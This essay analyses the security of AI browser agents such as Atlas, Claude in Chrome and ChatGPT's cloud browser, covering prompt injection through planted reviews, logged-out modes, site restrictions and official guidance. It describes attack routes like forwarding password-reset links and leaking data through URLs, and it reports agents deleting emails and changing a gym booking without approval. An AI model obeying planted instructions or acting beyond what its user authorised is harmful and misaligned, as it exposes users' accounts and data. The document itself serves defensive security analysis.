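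Willison also objected to how much Atlas relies on its users for security. On launch day, he wrote that its main defence seemed to be expecting people to watch the agent carefully at all times. Stuckey replied the next day and described the other protections. Willison called logged-out mode "very smart", but watch mode didn't appear on the two sites where he tried it. He said the security decisions that signed-in mode leaves to users were "an unfair burden to place on almost any user".

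Stuckey advised using signed-in mode for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". To follow that advice, a user has to know that a trusted shopping site also shows text written by strangers, and has to notice if the agent stops following the request many clicks into a task. Stuckey compared this to the early 2000s, when people had to learn about computer viruses. Willison answered that the average user never learned to avoid viruses, and that phones fared better because their operating systems tightly restrict what software can do.

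OpenAI's long-term goal is an agent that people can trust like a competent, security-aware friend. But an AI model faces no social consequences for abusing trust, and Willison said those consequences are the only reason he would lend a friend his signed-in browser.

Willison's general test for such systems is the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, and an agent in a signed-in browser has all three by default. Logged-out mode removes access to most of the private data. But the test covers only data theft. An agent hijacked inside someone's account can also place an order or delete files, so stopping it from sending data out doesn't make a signed-in browser safe.

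### How far he has moved since

Willison now thinks attacks are harder to carry out than they were in 2025, but he hasn't withdrawn his advice about what to expose to them. Most of what he wrote in 2026 concerns programming agents and email assistants, so this account of his current view of browser agents is partly inference.

He had his first useful result from a browser agent in December 2025, when Claude in Chrome took under two minutes to find a forgotten setting in his account at Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. He was signed in and watched the agent "like a hawk". He called the experience very positive but said he remained "deeply skeptical" of the whole category. Being signed in to a dashboard that shows mostly the owner's own settings is much safer than being signed in to a shop or an inbox. Two months later he had the agent add labels to a chart on a public website, which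 needed no account.

In June 2026 Willison discussed a public contest in which 2,000 people sent an AI assistant about 6,000 emails trying to extract a secret, and none succeeded. He accepted that the developers' training was making attacks much harder, but still advised against any deployment where an injection "could cause irreversible damage". Some of that caution is justified, because even if the attempts were independent and as skilled as a criminal's, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in 2,000. Under those assumptions, though, the true rate is probably far below the rates that alarmed him in 2025.

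He changed his mind more clearly about automatic review. In March he was unconvinced by any protection that relies on AI. By August he agreed that a second model reviews a programming agent's actions better than a person who must click "OK" every few steps, though he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Later that month he endorsed the security researcher Johann Rehberger's conclusion that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without the user's credentials. The nearest equivalent for a browser agent is a separate browser that isn't signed in to anything.

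Willison predicted that programming agents would have their equivalent of the Challenger disaster in 2026, referring to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after managers had grown used to warning signs. In May he noted that this hadn't happened yet. That is some evidence against his prediction, because millions of people have used agents in the meantime. His answer, borrowed from Rehberger, is that organisations easily mistake the absence of a successful attack for security and then relax their precautions. But this would explain any number of quiet years equally well, so it can't show that a disaster is coming.

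### Analysts and national cyber agencies

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner told companies to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, prompt injection was only one of its reasons. Gartner also feared that agents would book the wrong flights, enter passwords on phishing sites, send company data to AI providers' servers, and complete employees' mandatory security training for them. It expected organisations with little tolerance for risk to keep the block longer. Gartner doesn't appear to have revised this advice in 2026, but Google has since put an agent into Chrome, which many companies already use, so banning a few unfamiliar programs is no longer enough to follow the advice.

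The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has called for strict limits instead of a ban. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, contrasted prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can completely prevent SQL injection, but he called language models "inherently confusable" and doubted that anyone would ever fully prevent prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, it "may not be a good use case" for a language model.

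He also passed on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the printer example, an anonymous reviewer has no right to open the user's mail, so an agent that has read the review shouldn't have that right either. An agent in a signed-in browser breaks this rule on nearly every page that contains a stranger's text.

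In May 2026 the NCSC and five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It covers AI agents in general, not browser agents in particular. The agencies told organisations never to give agents broad access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this rules out using agents for most work in a company inbox. The NCSC also wrote in its own summary, reprinted by New Business, that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

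The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice in August, after a news report that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The report described no attacker. The assistant was doing what its user wanted in a way the user hadn't approved, and it couldn't undo the change. Keeping the agent out of the account would have helped, whereas detectors for planted instructions are no use in such a case.

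The NCSC, which is still preparing formal guidance, added interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. It told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent, and to include signed-in sessions when assessing the damage an agent could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It also recommended giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that cover only its task and expire quickly. An agent that uses its user's cookies has neither its own identity nor such limited credentials. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* points out that a website can't distinguish the agent's actions from the signed-in user's, so the site can't grant the agent fewer rights or show afterwards which of them acted.

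Official advice became more specific during 2026 and extended to individuals as well as organisations. The agencies still support using agents for suitable work, and their joint guidance, like the vendors' advice, recommends layered defences. But the agencies and vendors disagree about which tasks are suitable.

### What the vendors advise against

Anthropic's own safety advice is close to the agencies'. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts or investments, handle legal documents, process medical information, or work in company accounts that hold sensitive data. It tells users that the risk of a successful attack "is not zero" and that an attack could result in stolen data.

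The software allows much of what the advice discourages. The extension blocked financial sites during its pilot but now asks for permission before entering them. Anthropic still prohibits it from trading stocks. Anthropic is stricter with health data. The extension is off by default in organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. An administrator can turn it on, but Anthropic's contract for handling health data still doesn't cover it.

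These warnings deserve more weight than most product warnings because they apply specifically to the accounts where a hijack would harm the user most. Other product warnings are often broader than the danger, since companies write them partly to limit their liability. The warnings also conflict with uses Anthropic has promoted, such as expense reports, which usually involve the kind of work account on the list. A customer who followed the list could use the agent only on public websites, which Willison would accept, and a few low-stakes accounts.

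### Replies to this view

A browser agent gives scammers a second way into a user's accounts, because the user still reads email and can still be fooled. Defenders of these agents, including Anthropic, point out that people already fall for phishing without AI. That would be a reason to use an agent if it replaced a gullible person with a more careful reader, but it doesn't replace the user, and it can fall for ordinary phishing too. Within days of Atlas's launch, researchers at the security firm SquareX said they had led its agent to a fake login page for a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns*.

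Another reply is that bans don't work. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called Gartner's advice "a futile attempt to police a technology" that employees were already using. The security firm Cyberhaven said in October 2025 that 27.7% of organisations had at least one user with Atlas installed, according to *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner*. Atlas had been out for at most eleven days. But a company with thousands of employees counts even if only one of them installed it, and the figure doesn't measure what people do after a ban.

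This reply reflects a worry that people who give up a carefully tested agent will turn to a poorly tested one and give it the same logins. That would leave them worse off, and vendors do differ in how much testing they publish. But an employer can offer a substitute, such as an agent in a separate browser without company logins. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are "rarely sustainable" and recommended assessing each product's risks instead. For an individual at home, giving up the agent mostly means spending ten more minutes on a form.

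Defenders also say that many tasks need no account. Willison agrees, and regularly has programming agents use a browser without his logins. A planted review can still skew what such an agent recommends, but the user can check the recommendation before buying anything.

### Common ground with the case for hard limits

Willison belongs to both camps. He has called Google DeepMind's CaMeL his favourite credible approach to the problem. He also welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode because code enforces its limits, though he noted that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. Both camps refuse to treat a model's judgement as a security boundary, however well the model scores in tests.

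Until better designs arrive, people who rely on hard limits can accept an agent in a real account if code blocks the worst outcomes. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser security, took this position when Alger (2025) asked security leaders about Gartner's ban. He wanted "hard guardrails" and a limited set of sites. Opponents of using real accounts reply that limits in code have gaps too, and that users are the last to find out about them. In July 2026 Willison described a rule he had admired that restricted which web addresses Anthropic's Claude chatbot could open. A researcher found an exception in the rule and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception, which is a more dependable repair than retraining a model, but the product was already in use.

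A supporter of hard limits could let the agent read their email inbox and draft replies, as long as code stops it from sending anything or opening outside addresses. On the stricter view, users answer their own email and give the agent only work that needs no login.

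## Running the agent without the user's logins

The browser has to withhold the user's logins, because a hijacked agent will try to open the user's mail site even if the user gave it only work that needs no login. Logged-out mode and similar arrangements do this by keeping the user's session cookies away from the agent. OpenAI recommends them for any task that doesn't need an account, and Willison, who distrusts most other protections, also approves of them.

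People disagree about how much damage this prevents and whether users will accept the inconvenience. In July 2026 OpenAI launched a browser that couldn't sign in to anything, but by December its agents could sign in with the user's saved passwords.

### Four ways to withhold the logins

Atlas had the simplest version, letting users choose between logged in and logged out when they turned on agent mode. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, a logged-out agent used no pre-existing cookies and entered no account without the user's "specific approval". Sites therefore treated it as a new visitor. Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser* gives the example of Gmail, where the agent got the login page and the user had to sign in deliberately. When a task needed an account, such as one at a shop, OpenAI recommended limiting access by starting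 logged out and signing in only to that site, which kept the agent out of the user's email and bank accounts.

Other products need a workaround, such as the separate browser profile that Anthropic recommends for Claude in Chrome. A profile is a self-contained set of cookies, history, saved passwords and extensions, so an agent installed in a new one has none of the logins from the user's main profile. Researchers often discard the profile after use. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of what browser agents reveal through their behaviour, used a new temporary profile for every session so that no cookies, storage or history carried over. Most people would keep their second profile, and logins would slowly build up in it.

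Saved passwords can also undo the separation. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of web agent security, notes that an agent in a browser extension can't read the browser's password store but can use autofill to log in to websites. If the browser copies the user's saved passwords into the new profile, a hijacked agent may be able to log in as the user.

The built-in browser in ChatGPT's desktop app keeps its own cookies but also supports autofill and password management, so a user can easily have as many logins there as in Chrome. Some people may have started with saved logins, because Atlas users could export their cookies and passwords to the app before Atlas closed, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

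According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's cloud browser doesn't use the open tabs, history, saved passwords or extensions in the user's own browser. But a separate browser can still be signed in to the user's accounts.

| Arrangement | Existing logins at the start | How the agent can gain logins | Where the browser runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode in Atlas | None | The user approves a sign-in | The user's computer |
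| New browser profile | None | The user signs in, or autofill does | The user's computer |
| Built-in browser in the ChatGPT app | None, unless the user brought them from Atlas | The user signs in, or autofill does | The user's computer |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | None | The user completes a sign-in form or approves a saved login | A remote computer |

None of these arrangements covers apps that the user has connected to ChatGPT separately. In July, when the cloud browser couldn't sign in anywhere, OpenAI still suggested using it to track a package with "information from a connected email account". The agent could get that information through the app connection, without a cookie. A user who wants to keep the agent out of their inbox therefore has to disconnect the email app as well as log the browser out.

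### The printer task with and without logins

Suppose the user starts the printer comparison in an everyday browser that is signed in to the shop, their email and their bank. On the shop's site, the agent can see member prices, past orders and the option to pay with a stored card. When the agent follows the planted review's instructions to go to the mail site, the browser sends the mail cookie and the inbox opens. The agent can then search the messages, forward them or write to the user's contacts.

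Without the logins, the agent reads the same review and may still follow the injected instructions. If it goes to the mail site, the browser has no cookie to send, so the site returns a login page and the agent can't read the inbox. If the review instead tells the agent to order something from the same shop, there is no stored card to charge. The agent also can't write to the user's contacts from the user's account.

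Logging out also reduces the number of people who can attack the agent. Zenity Labs points out that every email, calendar invitation or social media post that a logged-in agent reads is a possible source of injection. An attacker who wants to hijack an agent that reads email needs only the user's address. To reach a logged-out agent, the attacker has to get text onto a page that the agent will visit, without knowing which pages those will be.

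Zenity Labs estimates that being logged in increases the possible impact of an attack "by orders of magnitude". This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it seems reasonable for anyone whose browser is signed in to their email and bank. The increase is much smaller for someone signed in only to a newspaper site.

For the basic printer task, the user gives up little. The specifications and reviews are public, and the user can open the recommended page in their own browser and pay there, though they may miss a member discount. But if they ask for a printer that takes the cartridges they bought last year, the logged-out agent can't look up the order, so the user has to find the cartridge model and type it in.

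### What a logged-out agent still exposes

An agent without accounts often needs more information in the request. To buy the printer as a guest, it needs a name, a delivery address and a card number, and a hijacked agent can leak all of these. Villa and Tan open their paper with the example of a shopper whose agent leaks her credit card details after reading a planted review. Logging out protects a card stored in the shop's account, but not one the user has pasted into the chat. OpenAI tells people never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details there.

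Zenity Labs found that Atlas could also use memories saved in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's definition of logged-out mode covers cookies and accounts but doesn't mention memories, so an agent that isn't signed in to any site might still have access to details such as where its user works.

Attacks can also work through saved memories. Zenity Labs planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and it later changed how Atlas answered a harmless question. In principle, ChatGPT could save an instruction from a web page during a logged-out task and then follow it during a logged-in one. Zenity Labs advises users to check their memories for anything suspicious, but that is hard to do with dots, the always-on assistants OpenAI introduced in September 2026. Users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories", according to OpenAI's help pages as quoted in Xcelcor's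 *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

A hijacked agent doesn't need an account to send the information out. It can add the user's home address to a link to the attacker's site and open the link. Zenity Labs thinks this is nearly impossible to prevent in a browser, which has to be able to contact any site. The agent could also use public forms. OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser to request quotes from businesses, and a hijacked agent could send such requests in the user's name without signing in to anything.

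Logging out doesn't prevent false answers. In the statement on Atlas that Willison reproduced, Dane Stuckey said an attacker might simply want to bias the agent's opinion while it shops. Villa and Tan treat fake reviews that only try to persuade as a problem that predates web agents and belongs to the sites hosting the reviews. That's fair for a review that lies about a printer's paper jams, which would mislead a person too. But if a review ordered its readers to recommend a particular printer, a person would ignore the order, while an agent might obey it and the user would see only the recommendation.

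If the browser runs on the user's computer, the agent may also be able to open pages that outsiders can't reach, such as those for a router's settings, a storage drive on the home network or a printer's controls. Some of these devices give anyone on the same network access without a password, so removing cookies doesn't protect them. OpenAI recommends its built-in browser for local development, which means opening pages that a program on the user's computer provides. A remote browser normally can't reach such pages because its requests come from another computer.

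An agent whose browser has no logins may still have considerable access elsewhere. *Mind the Web* observes that agents which run a clean browser on the user's machine typically also have access to the file system. OpenAI avoided this problem in Atlas by preventing the agent from reaching the user's files and other apps, running code in the browser or downloading anything.

Finally, a logged-out agent can ask the user to sign in. A hijacked agent might open the real mail site and report that it needs the inbox to finish comparing printers. The request is suspicious, but a user in a hurry may agree. If the agent already has the password, the attacker doesn't need the user's help. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites earlier research in which planted text presented a login as a required step, and agents submitted their users' credentials to the attacker's page.

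The same paper examines how planted text can lead an agent to authorize access that its task doesn't require. For example, a website may ask whether an outside app can use the user's account. If a signed-in agent approves, the app can stay connected to the account even after the user signs the agent out.

### How kept cookies undo the separation

Logged-out mode loses much of its value if the browser keeps the cookies from each sign-in. Operator's remote browser started with none of the user's logins, but by default it kept cookies between sessions. Suppose someone signed in to their email through Operator on Monday to find a receipt, then asked it on Thursday to compare printers, which needed no login. If the email session hadn't expired, the agent could still open the inbox.

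When Operator launched, Willison (2025) recommended starting a fresh session for every task (*3 posts tagged “openai-operator”*). For purchases, he suggested entering payment details only once the agent reached the checkout, then wiping the session immediately afterwards. A few weeks later, a security researcher got Operator to leak a private email address from a signed-in account. Willison wrote that keeping cookies by default made him nervous, because users could erase them but would easily forget to.

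People are especially likely to forget to erase the cookies because forgetting usually does no harm. Erasing them also slows the next task, since the user has to enter the password again and perhaps a code from their phone. So the people who use an agent most have the strongest reason to leave it signed in.

A remote browser with a few saved sessions is still safer than the user's everyday browser. If the user has signed in to two sites there, a hijacked agent can get into two accounts, instead of the dozens that may be open in the everyday browser. How much this helps depends on which accounts they are. An email account can be worth more to an attacker than all the others together, because many sites send password reset links there.

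### The cloud browser's move to signed-in use

ChatGPT's cloud browser couldn't log in to sites at launch, but about seven weeks later it could stay logged in. When OpenAI launched it with ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026, the browser opened only public pages. OpenAI wrote that the browser didn't accept credentials, use autofill or password managers, or complete payments. If a site required any of these, the task stopped. The browser could save cookies, but couldn't use them to sign in. The suggested tasks fit these limits, and included checking whether a restaurant had a table, finding a product in a nearby store and comparing flights.

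On 25 August, OpenAI began letting Plus and Pro subscribers use the browser on some sites that require a login. Its new examples included signing up for a utility plan, filling out passport renewal forms and checking the cost of an X-ray through an insurance portal.

A new sign-in form made this possible. When the agent reaches a supported login page, it pauses, and a second model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user then sees the site's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page before typing anything. The username and password go directly to the remote browser, hidden from the model, and ChatGPT doesn't store them, according to OpenAI. The browser keeps the session cookie for later tasks, and the agent resumes the current one.

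A model that never sees the password can't be tricked into typing it on an attacker's page, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can't try it on the user's other accounts. Some sites also require the password again before changing an account's email address or security settings, which may stop an agent that has only the cookie.

But Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* argues that "the password is not the problem". The session cookie alone lets the agent read messages, forward them, delete files or place an order. If the planted review hijacks an agent that is signed in to the user's email, the secure form offers no protection because the login is already complete.

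The phishing check has a similar limit. It can catch a fake login page because the address or the page is wrong, but if a hijacked agent asks the user to sign in to the real mail site, both are correct. Someone still has to notice that comparing printers doesn't require an inbox. The reviewing model might flag the request, but OpenAI describes it as looking for phishing and deception, not as deciding whether the task needs the account.

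OpenAI made signing in easier still on 2 December 2026. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that it opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers that day and let them sign in to websites with saved logins. The logins can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, 1Password or the password manager on the user's phone, and the user has to approve them. OpenAI says the model doesn't see the password when the login comes from 1Password. Xcelcor points out that the user approves the login once, not on every visit, because the dot stays signed in until the session expires. In October, 1Password had launched a product for using logins with AI agents, as *1Password launches solution for safely using logins with AI agents* (Hall, 2026) reports.

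Keeping login sessions open is riskier with a dot than with an agent that works only when given a task. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices an unexpected increase in the user's internet bill, or finds that a television they bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. To do this, the dot has to keep looking at web pages, emails or accounts without being asked, so it may read strangers' text at any hour while its sessions are open.

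OpenAI restricts what dots can do after signing in. It says the user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and that a dot is designed to ask before making a payment or booking. These rules leave out much of what a thief might want to do with an inbox, including reading it. Xcelcor advises starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later.

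### Whether people accept the inconvenience

OpenAI had evidently planned signed-in use of the cloud browser from the beginning. On the day it launched the cloud browser, it also announced the end of Atlas and promised that ChatGPT's browser would gain "account login support where available". This shows that OpenAI thought its customers would want logins, but the timing doesn't really support the idea that it added them because customers had tried the agent without them and found it too limited.

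At least one early tester wanted the agent to use their logins. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a writer who wanted to hand over the tedious, regular work of checking analytics and sponsors' bookings on sites that require a login. The test went badly on a Mac. The feature didn't work at all in Safari, some sites' security measures blocked the login, and at other times the login panel never appeared. On an iPhone, the writer signed in to two sites, one of them only after several rounds of a CAPTCHA, and the agent then collected and analysed the data as requested.

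Both logins were still active when the writer went back to the Mac. After so much trouble signing in, few people would erase the sessions and repeat the process for the next task. Developers could make fresh sessions more tolerable by using a password manager to speed up the login, although OpenAI has used one for an agent that stays signed in.

There is little data on how many useful tasks need a login, and no vendor appears to have published a figure. Research benchmarks don't provide one either, because they often leave out tasks with real consequences. *Odysseys* (2026), for example, tests agents on long tasks on the live web, but it consists mainly of browsing, searching and comparing, and avoids purchases and form submissions. Its scores don't measure how often people want an agent to work inside their accounts.

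OpenAI's current help page for the cloud browser lists seven suggested tasks, which give a rough idea of what the company expects. Comparing plans in a utility account and updating records in accounting software plainly need a login, and tracking a package uses a connected email account. Checking restaurants and comparing flights or products need no account. Whether saving apartment listings or preparing a booking at a motor vehicle office needs one depends on the site. The list is advertising, so it can't show what people actually ask for, but even on this list a good part of the work is possible without logging in.

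OpenAI could probably make a better estimate of how much work a logged-out agent can't finish, at least among people who knew about the limit and used the product anyway. Between 9 July and 25 August, every cloud browser task that required a login had to stop, so the company could have counted how often that happened.

OpenAI also does not appear to have published how often Atlas users chose logged-out mode. According to Zenity Labs, Atlas saved a user's first choice as the default, which gave users little reason to reconsider it. Someone who picked logged in for a grocery order would have stayed logged in for the printer comparison unless they changed the setting. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* reported that Atlas did warn users of agent mode that attackers might get past its safeguards and act as them on logged-in sites. Atlas could instead have started every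 task logged out and asked for a login only when a site required one, which would not have been necessary for the printer comparison.

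## Restricting which sites the agent may enter

An agent that signs in to a shop to look up an old order doesn't need to open the user's bank website. A site restriction can keep the agent off that website even when the browser holds the bank's login cookie, which gives some protection to people who won't use logged-out mode.

Vendors mostly restrict sites that deal with money, and sometimes health. Critics doubt that this covers the places where a hijacked agent does harm. An attacker who gets an agent into a mailbox, an online shop or a code-hosting site can do serious damage, and vendors don't name any of these among the categories they restrict.

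### Blocking, asking and approving

The strictest design blocks a whole category of sites, and the user can't override the block. A softer design also uses a list, but the agent asks the user before entering a listed site. With per-site permission, there may be no list. The agent asks about each new site, and the user can allow it once or permanently. An employer can instead set an allowlist, which confines the agent to approved sites.

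If the planted printer review tells the agent to open the user's mail, a block on bank sites doesn't stop it, and neither does a rule that the agent must ask the user before entering bank or clinic sites. With per-site permission, the agent has to ask before opening the mail site, unless the user approved that site for an earlier task. An allowlist stops the agent outright if the employer left the mail site off it.

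Anthropic has used all four designs. In its August 2025 pilot, it blocked Claude from sites offering financial services, adult content or pirated content. The University of Washington paper from early 2026 still described banking sites as blocked entirely. Anthropic now blocks only adult sites and known piracy sites, and Claude asks for permission before entering a financial site. The remaining blocks may keep the agent away from some malicious pages, but blocking piracy sites protects few accounts that a thief would want.

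Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Google builds Chrome from Chromium, an open-source project, so the code for this check is public. Before the agent goes to a new address, the browser checks the address against a list that Google supplies. If the browser can't consult the list, it refuses access, according to a comment in Chromium's code. If the site is on the list, a setting determines whether the browser asks the user or cancels the visit, and the default is to ask (Chromium, 2025). The code also enforces a separate blocklist, which Google can update without releasing a new version of the browser. The code doesn't show which sites are on either list.

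OpenAI leaves more to the user and says ChatGPT's cloud browser has three settings. With "Always ask", ChatGPT asks the user about every new site. With "Auto approve", it reviews the address and asks only if the address seems unsafe. OpenAI advises against the third setting, "Always allow", which lets ChatGPT open every site. Users can also allow or block individual sites, and those choices override the general setting. Allowing a site doesn't remove the separate confirmation before a payment or booking.

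"Auto approve" saves the user trouble but is poorly suited to stopping the printer attack. A hijacked agent trying to reach the inbox will go to the real mail site, whose address is safe. The visit is suspicious because the user asked about printers, and OpenAI doesn't mention checking whether the address fits the task.

OpenAI offers a Chrome extension that lets Codex, its programming agent, work on sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce for tasks that need the user's logins. Codex asks before using each new site, and the user can allow the site for the current chat, allow it permanently or decline. Another setting turns off these requests, and OpenAI labels that setting an elevated risk in *Codex Chrome extension*.

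Perplexity doesn't appear to have published a list of categories that Comet avoids by default. Instead, in November 2025 it added a panel to Comet's start page where users can block the assistant from working on particular websites or turn off its web actions entirely, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025). Comet also asks permission before sensitive steps such as logging in or completing a purchase, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. An agent already signed in to the user's mail doesn't need to log in, so the request for permission to log in won't appear when instructions planted in a review send it there.

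| Product | Blocked by default | Asks before entering | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Adult and known piracy sites | Financial sites | Permission for each site |
| Auto browse in Chrome | Sites on an undisclosed blocklist | Sites with highly sensitive financial or health data | Whether the agent may browse at all |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | No published category | Every new site | The general setting and rules for each site |
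| OpenAI's Chrome extension | No published category | Every new site | The general setting and rules for each site |
| Comet | No published category | No published category | Blocked sites, and whether the agent may act at all |

### From blocking to asking

Anthropic hasn't explained why it stopped blocking financial sites, but a block is hard to reconcile with the uses vendors advertise. Google suggests using its agent for "online finance chores like fetching receipts", and Anthropic had promoted its own for expense reports. A block forces the user to do the work by hand or find a less careful agent, while an agent that asks first can continue if the user agrees.

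Asking the user to approve a site also protects less than blocking it, because a block holds however persuasive the attacker is. A prompt depends on the user noticing that the visit makes no sense, and people who see many such prompts tend to stop reading them. An attacker can also pick a moment when the visit does make sense. If the user asked the agent to collect receipts from the bank, they'll approve the bank, and the restriction then gives no further protection.

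Asking about every site is more thorough but also more tiresome. Under "Always ask", a user who wants the agent to compare printers across five shops and two review sites must answer seven permission requests before getting a recommendation. OpenAI promotes the cloud browser as able to keep working after the user closes their computer, but the task stops while it waits for permission. Users who want it to continue while they are away have an obvious reason to switch to "Auto approve".

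Lists can also restrict the wrong sites. A filter for adult content might block a sexual health clinic, and one for finance might stop the agent at a newspaper's stock pages. Anthropic asks users to report sites its lists have missed but doesn't mention reporting sites restricted by mistake. No vendor appears to have published how often its restrictions interrupt legitimate work. However, Chromium's code includes a trial mode in which the browser asks Google's server whether a visit to a new site should go ahead, then records the answer without acting on it. Google could use these records to count how many ordinary visits a stricter rule would have interrupted.

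### The mailbox and other unlisted sites

Blocking an agent from a site may not protect the user's account there if the agent can read the user's email. When the site sends password resets by email, an attacker who has hijacked the agent can request a reset and have the agent forward the link. The attacker then chooses a new password and signs in from another computer, so the agent never opens the blocked site. Requiring a code from the user's phone as well would make this attack harder. Many banks ask for more than an emailed link, but shops and social networks are often easier targets.

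An attacker can also change the email address on an account so that later password resets go to them. Villa and Tan tested whether planted text could make an agent do this through a website's ordinary account settings. The agent made the change in one of 21 attempts without their defence, and never with it. That is a low rate, but the successful attempt involved only one site, which was neither a bank nor a clinic.

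Anthropic's best-known example of a successful attack also happened in a mailbox. Before Anthropic added new defences to the pilot, a malicious email caused Claude to delete the user's messages without the user's confirmation. The category block wouldn't have prevented this, because the pilot allowed email.

Harm on code-hosting sites can extend beyond the user. An agent signed in to one may be able to read an employer's private code or change software that other people run. These sites also let strangers post comments and bug reports, which an agent has to read if its user wants help answering them.

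*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how private information moves between sites like these. The researchers built imitations of websites in ten categories where people keep private information, including banking, email, shopping and pharmacies, and of five places where people post, such as Reddit, GitHub and Google Forms. The agent did an ordinary task on a private page, then another on a posting page. The posting page contained planted instructions to write the private information there. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted.

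Atlas leaked information from email pages in 12 of 15 runs, from shopping pages in 12 and from banking pages in 9. Comet leaked email information in 31 of 45 runs across three models. With so few runs, the gap between banking and email may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that leaks are concentrated on the sites vendors restrict. The experiment couldn't test the vendors' lists because it used imitation pages, which the lists wouldn't have covered.

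It does expose a weakness in checking only where the agent goes. In every run the user had sent the agent to the private page, so they would have said yes if asked before it entered the bank's site. The leak happened afterwards, on an unlisted site the user had also chosen. Wang and colleagues therefore built a defence that records which site each piece of information came from and asks the user before the agent writes it on a different one. The defence eliminated the leaks in their test and added 2% to 6% to the running time. It would also interrupt legitimate copying between sites, which Zverev and colleagues point out is necessary for many tasks.

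We don't know how well the vendors' lists cover even banks and clinics, because no independent researcher appears to have published a test of which ones trigger a restriction. The University of Washington researchers examined seven browsers, but they looked at what the agents could read and do on test pages. A useful test would try large banks, small credit unions, foreign banks, pension portals, pharmacies and patient records, since a list may well cover well-known institutions and miss the rest. Anthropic admits it's "unlikely that we've captured all sites" in its categories.

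### Strangers' text on trusted sites

Even a complete list of dangerous sites wouldn't stop instructions planted in a review from leading the agent to misuse the shop the user chose. A site restriction allows or blocks the review and the shop's own buttons together, because both come from the same address.

Such text is common. Villa and Tan used language models to search 5,664 saved pages from popular sites and recordings of people's web tasks for content written by users, outside sellers or advertisers. They found 90,408 instances, or about 16 a page.

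Only 1.2% of those instances contained anything the agent could click or fill in, so code can often separate a site's own controls from the material around them. A restriction could then apply to parts of a page. For example, an agent comparing printers could read the shop's pages and use its search box but have no working button for account settings. Villa and Tan's defence does roughly this, but none of the products compared here offers it.

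Pages can also include material from sites the agent never visited. Many contain frames, which display another site within the page, often for advertisements. The University of Washington researchers found that Gemini in Chrome, Claude, Comet and Atlas in agent mode all read the contents of frames from other sites, while the assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox didn't. An agent restricted to one approved shop may therefore read text from an unapproved advertiser. Anthropic says the employer lists for Claude cover the addresses it can "navigate to and act on", which doesn't obviously include text in a frame.

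### Chrome's origin sets

Google has designed a restriction that depends on the task, so an agent can enter the mail site when answering email but not when comparing printers. The restriction applies to origins, which are combinations of protocol, host name and port in a web address. A company's mail and document services therefore usually have different origins, even when they share a domain.

For each task, Chrome is meant to keep two sets of origins, read-only and read-writable. The agent may read pages from read-only origins but can't click or type there. It may read, click and type on read-writable origins. In the printer comparison, an independent review site could be read-only, since the agent needs to read its articles but has no reason to post. A shop would be read-writable so that the agent can search it and fill a cart. The user's mail site would be in neither set.

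The planning model proposes origins, and a separate gate decides whether each one is relevant to the task. Like Chrome's vetting model, the gate never receives page content. When the planted review leads the planner to propose opening a mail site, the gate receives the proposal and the request about printers, but not the review's explanation of why the inbox is needed, so it should refuse. The planner can use pages the user has shared with it, but it can't add an origin without the gate's approval.

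Code can then enforce the decision. The browser can withhold anything outside the readable set from the model, including frames from unrelated sites, so an injection in an advertisement from one of those sites never reaches the model. The agent can send information from the readable sites only to the writable ones. If it may read four sites and write on two, an attacker who hijacks it can send what it has read only to those two.

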